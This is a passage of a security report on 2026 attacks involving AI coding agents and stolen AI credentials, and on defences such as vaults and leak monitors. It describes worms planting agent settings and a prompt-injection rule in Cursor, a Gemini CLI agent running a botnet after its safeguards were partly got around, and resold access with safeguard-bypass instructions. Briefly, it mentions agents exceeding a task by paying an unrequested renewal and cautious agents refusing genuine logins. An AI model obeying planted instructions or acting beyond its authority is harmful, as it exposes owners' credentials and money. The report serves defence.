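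In late March 2026, a criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP, and that Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed to have compromised several popular projects on GitHub, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). These included the model gateway LiteLLM and Trivy, which scans software for security flaws. The group added a credential stealer called SANDCLOCK, which copied Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens from machines that build software automatically. It then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from these credentials.

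Mandiant responded to many incidents connected with this campaign, but Google doesn't give the number of victims or the total loss. It says the LiteLLM compromise could have exposed many AI keys. Some of the same information may have come from ordinary break-ins elsewhere. In May, for example, Braintrust told all its customers to replace the model API keys they had stored with it, after an intruder compromised the Amazon account that contained them. Secure Blink reports that Braintrust had confirmed only one affected customer at that point.

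By September, UNC6780 was using a stealer called Dustmaker, which takes tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines. The group uses the tokens to publish poisoned packages that pass automated trust checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Dustmaker also hides files in the project folders that AI coding assistants use, and that the group sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals.

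### A worm that returns with Claude Code

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, which is malware that copies itself to new victims. It began spreading on May 11, 2026, and investigators link it to TeamPCP. According to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*, it compromised over 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including packages from the AI company Mistral. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The packages belonged to TanStack, which makes widely used tools for building websites.

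Suppose the online shop's developer installs one of these packages. The infection would go roughly like this:

1. The malware copies her GitHub tokens, her Amazon cloud credentials and any secrets it can reach in the company's vault.
2. It uses a stolen token to add files to her own projects, including settings for Claude Code and for the code editor VS Code.
3. A colleague opens one of those projects, and the new settings start the malware on his computer.

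The last two steps come from Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*. (The 400 in that headline probably counts malicious versions, because the article itself gives 170 packages.)

Claude Code lets users set a command to run whenever a session starts. Flashpoint, a security company, explains that the worm adds its own command to this setting. Even if the developer deletes the poisoned package, the worm can come back the next time she starts Claude Code.

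The worm also creates a GitHub token on the infected machine. If somebody revokes that token before disabling the worm, the worm deletes everything in the user's home folder. Victims of token theft usually want to revoke tokens straight away, so they may trigger the deletion.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traced a ransom incident to the TanStack packages it used. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. The company also hired Mandiant to carry out an independent audit.

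### Miasma and the one written instruction

A related worm, Miasma, appeared on June 1, according to the security company Tenable. It spread through 57 npm packages and also directly into people's projects on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found the worm's files in 123 repositories. Downloading an infected project was safe, but opening it in an AI coding tool could start the malware.

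The worm planted five triggers in each project it altered, all of which led to the same malicious program.

| Trigger | What starts the program | Does a model have to obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings | Starting a session | No |
| Gemini CLI settings | Starting a session | No |
| VS Code task | Opening the folder | No |
| Project's test command | Running the tests | No |
| Cursor rule | An instruction to the agent to run the program | Yes |

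Only the Cursor rule is indirect prompt injection. It presents the malicious program as a normal part of setting up the project, and Cursor's model has to read the rule and act on it. SafeDep doesn't report how often the model did so. With Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the software around the model runs the command when a session opens, so the infection would happen even if the model could spot every planted instruction. Tenable calls this software the "harness" and describes it as both the target of the attack and its means of spreading.

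Once the worm had a token, it set up a public GitHub repository for stolen credentials. About 25 seconds later, it altered five projects belonging to one developer in 49 seconds. The developer lost access to his account during the incident, so his wife had to publish the warning.

The attackers also used a contributor's stolen token to alter a Microsoft project, and backdated the change to 2020 so that it would attract less attention. Antunovic's *Miasma Worm* reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. Sources differ slightly on the timing. SafeDep dates the GitHub attacks to June 3, while Tenable and Antunovic date the wave that targeted coding assistants to June 5.

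The number of infected repositories is probably higher than 123, because GitHub's search covers only the main branch of each project. The number of victims is a separate figure, because somebody still had to open an infected project or run its tests, and SafeDep doesn't say how many people did. The worm's operators had 236 repositories for stolen credentials under one account and more than 200 under another. This suggests many successful thefts, though several repositories could come from one victim.

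It's also uncertain who ran Miasma. Antunovic attributes it to TeamPCP, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that UNC6780's malware is now open source, and Google expects other criminals to imitate it. Similar code is therefore weaker evidence of a common author than it would be if the malware were still private.

### The same trick against chosen companies

Attackers can also change a coding agent's settings to target particular victims. Google describes attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe by MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a group it suspects is North Korean. The group created fake recruiters with AI-generated photographs, invited people to bogus online meetings and persuaded them to run "diagnostic" scripts. Help Net Security reports that the intruders then changed Claude Code's settings in internal code repositories, so that starting the agent would download a backdoor.

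The attackers named the GitHub tokens they created after Microsoft Copilot to make them look routine. Mini Shai-Hulud's operators had similarly put Claude's name on unauthorised code changes. Such disguises will be hard to notice at companies where agents create tokens and change code every day.

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE got in by deceiving people, then used the coding agent to install more malware. The public account doesn't mention what was stolen.

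### Six hours and thousands of credentials

Like ARTEX and Skynet, the agents in other cases belonged to the attackers. In spring 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a team of AI agents there. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, fixed technical problems as they arose and kept changing the address their traffic came from. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it compromised thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

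Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* explains that working from the first victim's cloud gave the attacker legitimate internet addresses. This helped the attacker steal from other victims, because anyone checking the traffic would have seen requests from a real organisation.

Planning and building this attack took only part of a day, which is relevant to the fixed cost of a mass attack (F in the profit formula). Google hasn't published how the attacker got into the cloud account, how many of the stolen credentials worked or what anyone lost.

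Google also found an exposed server for a system called "Recon", which soon became a dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The server had an OpenClaw folder and files of instructions and knowledge for agents, so its operator probably used OpenClaw. However, nobody has shown that the secrets came from victims' agents. The dashboard checked whether each secret was valid, so some had probably stopped working, but the published accounts don't include the number.

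Google describes Recon as a move from infostealers that depend on people infecting their own computers to agents that search servers for secrets. The two methods can easily coexist, because an agent that searches servers won't find the files on the shop developer's laptop, which an infostealer can collect without an agent.

By November, Google had evidence that criminals had run a fully automatic attack against real targets, which it had not yet seen in September. A multi-agent system called exploit_agent compared versions of popular web applications before and after security fixes, worked out what each fix had repaired, then wrote and launched an attack without needing a person's approval. The server that ran it also held data stolen from victims and scripts that removed other attackers' tools from compromised websites.

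### An agent that ran an ordinary botnet

A Russian-speaking man who calls himself "bandcampro" used Google's Gemini CLI to run a botnet in a dental clinic. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on 200 of his session logs from March 19 to April 21, 2026.

When security software began blocking his old control channel, he told the agent to read a migration guide it had helped him prepare. The agent set up a new server, found out why requests were failing and fixed them. He gave orders in ordinary Russian, for example by asking which machines were online or what interesting files one of them had. The infected computers gave him access to the clinic's patient database.

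The new server was running within the six minutes given in TrendAI's title, but no infected machine had connected to it by then. The agent eventually worked out that the old and new servers were competing for the connections, and told him to shut down the old one. The machines reconnected two hours and 40 minutes after he had started, including a break. TrendAI's claim that he did only 11% of the work may understate how much he did, because the figure is his share of the text in the logs, and language models write a lot.

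He also gave the agent a stolen collection of passwords, and it found a company that the victim could log in to, a way to use the company's network login, and an internal administration page. The attempt failed because the conversation grew too long for the model to keep track of. Another time, he asked for a program that would spread across a network by itself. Gemini refused, although his instructions had got around its safeguards for many other tasks, and he dropped the idea.

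If a model provider had banned his account, he would have lost his assistant, but the eight computers would have stayed infected. He kept the instructions for rebuilding the system in three text files totaling about five kilobytes, and could have given them to a different agent.

### Looking for a botnet of hijacked agents

The table sorts the cases by how the attacker first got in.

| Case | Entry route | What was taken | What gave control | Confirmed loss |
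|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Direct access to an agent | One API key | Text, then a remote login | About $600,000 of free credits |
| METR, May | Probing of public services | Nothing, METR believes | Attackers gained no control | None |
| OpenClaw user | Infostealer copying files | Token, private key and memory files | Malware | The files; no known use of them |
| UNC6780, March | Poisoned packages and pull requests | Cloud keys and GitHub tokens | Malware | No total published |
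| Mini Shai-Hulud | Poisoned packages and project files | Cloud and GitHub credentials | Malware | Ransom incident at Grafana Labs; no total |
| Miasma | Poisoned packages and project files | Cloud, GitHub and other credentials | Malware, which text could start in Cursor | 73 Microsoft repositories disabled; no total |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | People tricked into running scripts | Not published | Malware | Not published |
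| Six-hour campaign | Break-in to a cloud account | Thousands of credentials | Attacker's own agents | No total published |
| Recon | Not published | Over 23,800 secrets | Attacker's own agents | No total published |
| bandcampro | Malware; first entry not published | Access to a patient database | Malware | No sum published |

None of these cases shows a standing botnet of hijacked agents. The two worms come closest, because they reached many developers and could return when a coding agent started. Mini Shai-Hulud also used GitHub for command and control. But the malware carried out the attack, and the coding agent mostly served to start it. Either worm could also infect a developer who had never used an AI agent, through a poisoned package.

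In METR's case, an attacker did gain control through text, but the report describes only one request to one agent. After that, the attacker had a stolen key that worked anywhere and a remote login that didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Google also reports a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours, but nothing in the account suggests that the botnet's members were AI agents.

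Attackers have a reason to switch from text instructions to malware when they can, since ordinary bots follow commands more reliably than agents do. Text instructions are more useful for gaining initial access, or for controlling a hosted assistant when the attacker can't reach its owner's machine.

A botnet of hosted assistants could also be hard to find, because the assistants would use their own accounts and normal tools. If the instructions are stored in a hosted service's memory, the provider may be the only one able to see that thousands of accounts are following them. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large botnet that spends its victims' money, since some victims would notice the charges. It is much weaker evidence against a small botnet that only reads their email.

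## The market for stolen access to AI

A thief can use an agent's stolen credentials or sell them. The attackers that Amazon's decoys recorded kept the keys they stole and used them to find more. Others sell theirs, and the price per secret is the resale value (v) in the profit formula for a mass attack. Most of the evidence about this market comes from companies that read criminal forums and Telegram channels, study stolen data that sellers give away, or investigate victims' bills.

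### Four goods from one laptop

Suppose an infostealer infects the laptop of the online shop's developer. Criminals could sell four different things as a result.

| What they sell | Likely buyer | What the price depends on | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a paid model | Someone who wants a cheap or unrestricted model | The provider's official price | The owner or provider cancels the key |
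| Raw stolen credentials | Criminals with tools for sorting them | Their age, and how many people have copies | Expiry, new passwords and revoked keys |
| Entry to the shop's network | Extortion groups and fraudsters | What the shop could pay, and what the login can reach | The shop notices or changes the login |
| Control of the running agent | Someone interested in its owner | What the agent knows and which accounts it can use | The owner removes the agent or locks the intruder out |

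A customer who pays a reseller for use of a model may never see the developer's API key. The reseller passes the customer's prompts to the model and switches to another stolen key when the developer's stops working, so a subscription can outlast any one key. Someone who buys raw credentials has to find out which ones work. A broker selling entry to the shop's network has already checked that the access works, and can charge for doing so.

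The buyer loses control of the agent when its owner shuts them out, for example by revoking a token. Any memory files the buyer has already copied keep some of their value, because the old conversations in them remain exposed.

### Discounts of up to 97%

The cheapest offers are for shared consumer accounts. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes an advert for ChatGPT Plus at $6.99 for one month or $34.99 for a year. The renter uses the account alongside its original owner. The yearly price is less than $3 a month, possibly because the seller expected many of the accounts to stop working long before the year ended.

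Google found discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

Larger services buy or collect stolen access and resell it by subscription. Google calls them LLM Mixers and says they are often separate from the people who break into companies. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of the best models, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. A criminal who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made over 500,000 requests to models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

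Jet Night would need more than 16,000 subscribers at $60 to take in $1 million in a month. A victim's loss, such as METR's $600,000 in credits, is therefore a poor estimate of what the thief earned.

Google argues that Jet Night could only make a profit at that price with stolen keys. The argument is weak, because a service called Poison Claude charges even less and apparently doesn't need them. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Poison Claude sells access to Anthropic's models at 5 to 15% of the official price per token. Its operators say they use accounts that come with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives to new customers. Okta thinks somebody probably registered those accounts fraudulently, which would cheat Amazon but wouldn't run up a bill for another customer. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* nevertheless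 presents Poison Claude as a marketplace for stolen logins.

Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night, and the service has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys. Both are stronger evidence against Jet Night than its price.

Resellers can also save money by advertising an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one, which customers may not notice. They can sell any credentials that appear in customers' prompts, too.

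Poison Claude's operators accidentally left open a status page that showed 881 users, 872 of them active. That number is more believable than most in this market because they hadn't meant to publish it. The service is probably much smaller than its Chinese competitors. People in China often can't buy American models directly, and Okta believes the Chinese-language grey market is much larger than the English-language criminal one. Researchers who mostly read English-language forums could miss a large part of the trade.

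### Two resale operations

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a marketplace that they investigated for the company Pillar Security. The site, silver.inc, offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% off. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. They say the operation worked in three steps:

1. Bots scanned the internet for model servers and MCP servers that didn't require a login.
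2. On average two to eight hours later, computers linked to silver.inc tested what they had found, checking which models each server offered and how good the answers were.
3. The marketplace sold access to customers.

Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Only some came from silver.inc; by late January, a separate campaign against MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic.

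Cohen and Fogel describe the scanners, testers and sellers as a coordinated supply chain, but the delay of a few hours is weak evidence that the scanners and testers worked together. They accept that silver.inc may have just followed public scan results. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* also doesn't describe a test purchase that was traced to a victim's server. Its evidence that a commercial reseller was testing strangers' servers is good, but its evidence that customers' prompts ran on them is weaker.

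The targeting can be both systematic and opportunistic, since silver.inc's computers seem to have tested whatever open servers turned up. Cohen and Fogel call it systematic rather than opportunistic, but they also say that requiring a login would keep such attackers out.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 resold access to the company's Azure OpenAI service using keys stolen from Microsoft customers. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and in February 2025 it publicly named four alleged members of the group, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly, then sold access to the models along with instructions for getting around their safeguards. Some buyers made fake sexual images of celebrities.

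These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case, not a court's findings. If they are true, some customers wanted a model that would do things blocked on ordinary accounts. Such customers might pay more than the official price, so we can't infer from the usual discounts what stolen access is worth to every buyer.

### Why some stolen credentials are free

Infostealer operators often rely on other people to spread their malware. Boyton and Sancho report that operators now recruit affiliates, who can keep up to 70 to 80% of the revenue. A group called CLR Team paid its affiliates 85% and kept 15% without having to find any victims itself.

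Affiliates pay nothing in advance, which removes much of the fixed cost of an attack (F in the profit formula), so a beginner can afford to try a campaign that may fail. Boyton and Sancho found that 77% of CLR Team's users had campaigns lasting only 4 to 14 days. When police disrupted Lumma, the group replaced it with another infostealer, Rhadamanthys, so affiliates could continue without finding a new supplier.

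So many people are now selling logs that prices have fallen, and logs that contain only passwords have lost value. Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that sellers offer session tokens with "checkers", programs that test whether a stolen token still works.

Some sellers give away part of their stock to attract subscribers. Kirk's employer, Okta, analysed one free batch, posted on Telegram on August 2, 2026, with data from 5,871 infected computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that the batch included 24 working API keys for four AI services, about one for every 245 computers. Paid logs may well contain more, since sellers have little reason to give away their best logs.

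The batch also contained 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, of which 164 had not passed their expiry date. Some of those may still have been useless, because an owner can log out early and a company can block logins from unfamiliar addresses. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected computers had AI-related tokens is true only if one counts general Google logins, which open Gmail as well as Gemini. Anthropic tokens were on 404 computers, about 7% of the total.

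### Prices and sales in 2026

According to Biometric Update, Google reported in September 2026 that more people were trying to buy and sell AI accounts and that the average advertised price per account had more than doubled during the year. Demand was strongest for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

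Google's figure is probably an average advertised price rather than an average sale price. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account, describes it as an average transaction price, but also says that Google was monitoring dark-web forums, where adverts are much easier to see than completed deals.

The average could also double without any account becoming more expensive. Suppose nine accounts are advertised at $10 and one at $110, for an average of $20. If a year later seven are advertised at $10 and three at $110, the average is $40. Something like this may have happened, because AI companies now sell subscriptions at very different prices.

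Kasada, which sells protection against bots, says it measured average sales of 3,845 paid AI accounts a day on the criminal marketplaces it monitors in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day three months earlier, while supply hardly changed.

If supply had been fixed, a 640-fold rise in demand would probably have much more than doubled the price. Google and Kasada may have been watching different markets, or sellers may have had a huge unsold stock. Or Kasada may measure supply by counting adverts, each of which can sell thousands of accounts. One big new seller could then explain much of the increase.

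Sellers also lie to customers and researchers. Okta contacted one who wanted $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely promised that its free trial would turn into a paid membership. The criminal forum BreachForums had already banned this seller, who had a history of cheating customers. Recommendations don't help buyers much either. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two newcomers who advertised access to AI models and quickly received endorsements from other accounts, which could have belonged to genuine customers, friends or the sellers themselves.

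Nearly everyone who measures this market, including Google, Okta, Pillar and Kasada, also sells protection against it, and so has a reason to publish alarming numbers. Even so, the market probably grew in 2026, though no one knows by how much. Google saw more buyers as well as more sellers, and its incident response business worked with victims who were left with bills.

### An agent for $25,000

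On February 22, 2026, a BreachForums user called "fluffyduck" offered to sell access to the computer of a British chief executive, including his OpenClaw agent. The seller asked for $25,000 in cryptocurrency but was open to offers. *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026) reports that the executive's company builds industrial automation equipment and has between 11 and 50 employees.

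The advert promised full control of the computer, the company's database and administrator access to its website. It also promised the agent's conversations and memory, the login for its control panel, the token for its Telegram bot and the keys to a share-trading account. According to the seller, the chief executive had told the agent about his wife, children and hobbies, and was chatting to it while the seller wrote the advert.

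There is no public evidence that the seller's claims were true. The seller had joined the forum that month and had ten posts and no reputation. Simonovich doesn't report that anyone verified the access or bought it. He calls the advert one of the first of its kind. There seems to be no public record of a confirmed sale of control over a particular person's agent.

Simonovich, whose employer Cato Networks sells tools for blocking unauthorised AI assistants, considers the agent the most valuable part of the sale. The seller may not have agreed, because the advert's title lists control of the computer, the database and administrator access before the agent. A buyer who controlled the computer could read OpenClaw's files anyway, since they are plain text. The $25,000 covered everything, so we can't infer the price of the agent alone. The advert also doesn't show that the intruder got in through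 the agent.

Simonovich is probably right that an agent's memory can save an intruder work. Someone who buys ordinary network access has to find out who matters at the company and where the money is, but an agent's owner may have already told it both. That helps a buyer who wants to defraud that owner, but there may be few such buyers. A seller who needs money quickly would probably do better to extract the agent's keys and sell them separately, because a key is useful even to buyers with no interest in its owner.

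## Tests and limits of the defences

Criminals can sell an agent's key because the agent holds a copy that works anywhere. A vault is a separate program that keeps the credentials and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. Researchers have tested vaults and theft-detection methods only in small experiments. For most other defences, such as short-lived tokens and spending caps, the best evidence is how they work and what they would have changed in known thefts.

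### How a vault keeps a key from the agent

Suppose the online shop's developer moves her GitHub token into a vault.

1. She stores the token along with the address of the only service that should receive it. This record is called a connector.
2. The agent gets the connector's name but not the token.
3. When the agent needs a file, it writes a request to GitHub that names the connector.
4. The vault checks the destination. If it is GitHub, the vault adds the token and sends the request.
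5. GitHub's reply goes back to the agent.

The token never enters the model's text, so planted instructions can't make the model print it. This removes the first two stages of the credential exposure chain.

Chen and colleagues recommend a similar separation for skills, which would run with their own memory and network access. They also suggest removing recognisable credentials from a program's output before the model reads it. Such a filter could catch the API key in the sales-report task, but only if it recognised a key in the middle of a command line.

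### Sixteen checks of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault on September 27, 2026. They ran code in the product's sandbox, a closed environment for agents. They gave the code one connector at a time, first for the economic data service FRED and then for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each of the 16 checks beforehand.

All 16 tests came out as expected. The code fetched details of a GitHub account without holding a token, so the vault must have added it. The researchers searched 20 environment variables and looked for 12 files where programs often keep credentials, but found no secrets. They also sent requests to three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and no token came back. OpenAI's server rejected a request because it had no key, which shows that the vault hadn't sent the GitHub token there.

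The FRED connector failed, however, because the vault put the key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately because no key leaked, but it could still lead to a leak if a developer responds by pasting the key into the chat.

These checks tested the sandbox without having a model read planted text and try to obey it. The researchers also didn't test redirects, in which one site sends a request on to another, or measure how quickly the vault can replace a key. The checks are good evidence that the design can work, but 16 checks of one product by the people who sell it can't establish a failure rate.

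*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared a similar design with two ordinary setups that gave the agent its credentials directly. When prompts asked for an API key, the ordinary setups revealed it every time. CapSeal never did, which is unsurprising because its agent had no key to reveal. With SSH keys, none of the three systems leaked anything. CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, so speed is no reason to avoid such a design.

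A vault also needs protection from malware on its own machine. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights, which would let him read the vault's memory.

### Misusing an action the agent may take

A vault can't distinguish a request that reflects the user's wishes from one that reflects a stranger's. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none.

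*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify who is calling but not that the request came from an email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat separately from token theft because nobody has stolen a token.

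To prevent misuse, separate software that planted text can't influence has to decide whether an action fits the task. For the shop's sales report, a rule might let the agent read the sales table and post in one Slack channel. A payment would then fail even if the model had been tricked into attempting it. CapSeal can enforce some rules of this kind, such as limiting a credential to one web address, one form of request and a set number of uses.

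Jin and colleagues tested whether prompts could make an agent send a request to an unapproved address or run a forbidden command. No prompt succeeded against either CapSeal or the ordinary setups, so the test shows no improvement from CapSeal. The paper's margins of error imply about 100 trials of each system.

It matters when permissions are checked, too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an imaginary company that reviews its purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. The agencies recommend checking authorisation again for each request.

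These checks are useful even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent that comes across a subscription renewal while processing an approved invoice. The agent may try to pay the renewal too, because it seems to be part of the job.

Fixed rules work less well when a harmful action looks like a normal one. A rule can stop a support agent from sending one customer's records to another, but it can't reliably separate honest refund requests from dishonest ones. A person can review the doubtful cases, though someone who must approve hundreds of routine actions a day may stop reading them.

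Kenney and colleagues accept this limit. They used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to rate the likelihood and severity of eight threats from one to five, then multiplied the two ratings. With a vault, the score for pasted secrets fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and connectors with too many permissions from 20 to 15. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection test against agents that use a vault.

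### Detecting a leak before the model writes it

Some agents will still have secrets in their context. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype for these agents, which combines three monitors.

One monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An attacker can have a key encoded so that a filter on the output won't recognise it, but the model still has to use the key to encode it. The monitor works in three steps:

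1. It records activations from the last quarter of the model's layers for 500 harmless prompts, to learn what is normal.
2. For each new prompt, it measures how far the activations at the end of the prompt differ from normal. Activations at the key itself wouldn't help, because these models process text in order and an instruction that comes after the key can't affect them.
3. A small classifier turns the differences into a decision before the model writes its first word.

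Chauhan and Revankar tested the monitors on attacks from public collections and on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Monitors in use | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three | 94% | 1.8% |
| All except activations | 71% | 0.8% |

Real attacks may be rare, in which case most alarms would be false even at an error rate of 1.8%. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 prompts, the full system would catch 94 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,800 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. If every alarm stopped the agent, the owner would lose some useful work. CredLeakBench found a more severe form of this trade-off when cautious agents refused genuine logins.

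The activation monitor needs access to the model's internals, so the shop's developer couldn't run it on a model she reaches through an API, although the company that provides the model could. The researchers tested it on four small open models. The prototype doesn't cover credentials that leave through tool arguments, which is how agents send many of their credentials. Chauhan and Revankar call this gap a severe blind spot.

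#### Canaries in the model's context

Another monitor plants fake "canary" credentials in the text the model reads and searches the model's output for them, so it can detect a leak before anyone uses a credential. To make the fakes convincing, the researchers measured which characters tend to follow each other in each type of credential.

They also calibrated the alarm by scoring a set of harmless outputs for signs of a leaked canary, then setting the threshold so that very few would exceed it. In a small test, calibration raised coverage, the share of cases within the intended limit, from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. The chance of spotting a leaked canary was 99% with or without calibration, so the main gain is that nobody has to set the threshold by hand. The method assumes that later harmless outputs resemble those in the calibration set.

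If the attacker takes one visible credential at random, the chance of catching him is

k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of canaries, m is the number of real credentials the model can see, and β is the chance of missing a leaked canary. With four canaries, one real key and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is 79%. It is much lower if something in the text shows the attacker which key is real. If a vault has removed the real key, m is zero and the chance of detection rises to 99%, so vaults and canaries work well together.

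#### Secrets that leak one character at a time

An attacker can also ask for a key in small pieces, so that no single reply looks suspicious. The remaining monitor compares each reply with the real secret and 16 false ones. The score rises with how much better the reply fits the real secret than the false ones, up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. The monitor adds up the scores over the conversation and blocks the reply when the total reaches a limit, which was 10 bits in the main test.

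In 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, this method detected 90% of the slow leaks, on average at the ninth turn, and the researchers report no false blocks. A filter that judged each turn separately detected 12%. The attacks the monitor missed came early and ended before the total reached the budget. At one character a turn, a thief stopped at the ninth turn would have at most nine characters, which is a small part of most API keys but might be the whole of a short password. The total also resets to zero in a new conversation, so a patient attacker could start another one to steal more.

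### What simpler controls block

Few owners can install an activation monitor, but most can limit what their agents' credentials allow. The table compares six simpler controls against the three routes for compromising an agent: copied files, planted text and direct access.

| Control | Where it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Copied files: a stolen token soon stops working | Planted text and direct access, because the agent keeps getting new tokens |
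| Narrow scope | All three routes: the attacker can do less | Misuse of whatever the token still permits |
| Outbound network limits | Planted text: the agent can't send secrets to unknown sites | Permitted sites, and direct access, because the agent can simply answer the intruder |
| Spending caps | All three routes: the bill is smaller | Theft of data, and spending below the cap |
| Canary credentials | Any route, if the attacker tries to use the fake key | An attacker who steers the agent without taking a key |
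| Automatic revocation | Copied files and published keys, once something detects the theft | Undetected thefts, and planted text in the agent's memory |

Limits on outbound connections also make it harder to use planted text to install ordinary malware. NVIDIA points out that these limits can block remote-access programs as well as the theft of key files, and recommends requiring a person's approval for new connections. But the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent sent secrets out through GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. The sandbox's limits also don't apply to an infostealer running outside it.

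Automatic revocation may not stop an agent mid-task if the system checks permissions only when a task begins. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore argues that revocation must interrupt tasks already under way. Revoking access automatically might also trigger the Mini Shai-Hulud worm to delete the user's files.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends several of these controls in interim advice published on August 20, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed incidents in which AI agents took actions nobody had approved. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that last for the shortest practical time. It says that a proxy can add credentials to requests without showing them to the agent, as a vault does, and that the network should refuse connections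 by default. Graham Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* adds that the NCSC ranks network restrictions in four levels, from unlimited access to a locally run model with no outside connection.

The strictest level would stop most attacks that arrive through the internet, but it would also stop the shop's agent from using Slack. The NCSC suggests deciding first how much independence an agent needs. Its earlier guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, also recommends revoking any extra access as soon as a task is complete. These recommendations fit the known attacks, but the published accounts don't include tests of how many attacks they would stop.

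### METR's changes

After the March theft, METR clarified its rules about putting its credentials on machines it doesn't control, and introduced a formal security review for applications that researchers make public. A review might have caught the faulty login page that exposed the agents. METR also expanded its monitoring, removed alerts that were mostly noise, and added spending alerts to keys where possible. An alert is weaker than a spending cap because somebody has to respond to it, but METR had no way to cap spending on the stolen key at the time.

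After the attacks in May, METR moved its public services to a separate environment so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. It also hired a security lead, set up monitoring for unusual key use, made some credentials expire sooner and reduced permissions. These changes address both incidents well, but METR hasn't published a test of them.

### How much of a three-week theft could an owner prevent?

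METR's thief used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, an average of $28,600 a day or $1,190 an hour. With a spending cap, the thief's total is

loss = days until discovery × the smaller of (unused allowance per day, thief's normal use per day)

The table shows how hypothetical safeguards would have affected the theft, assuming the thief's use was steady and the provider enforced each limit immediately. The unused allowance is what remains under the cap after the owner's use.

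| Safeguard | Further assumption | Thief's total | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | He copies one new token and can't get another | $1,190 | 99.8% |
| One-hour token | He can't get another, but uses it at $125,000 an hour | $125,000 | 79% |
| One-hour token | He keeps getting new tokens for three days | $85,700 | 86% |
| One-hour token | He keeps getting new tokens for three weeks | $600,000 | 0% |
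| Cap with $5,000 a day unused | Nobody notices | $105,000 | 82.5% |
| Cap with $5,000 a day unused | The owner revokes the key when it hits the cap on the first day | $5,000 | 99.2% |
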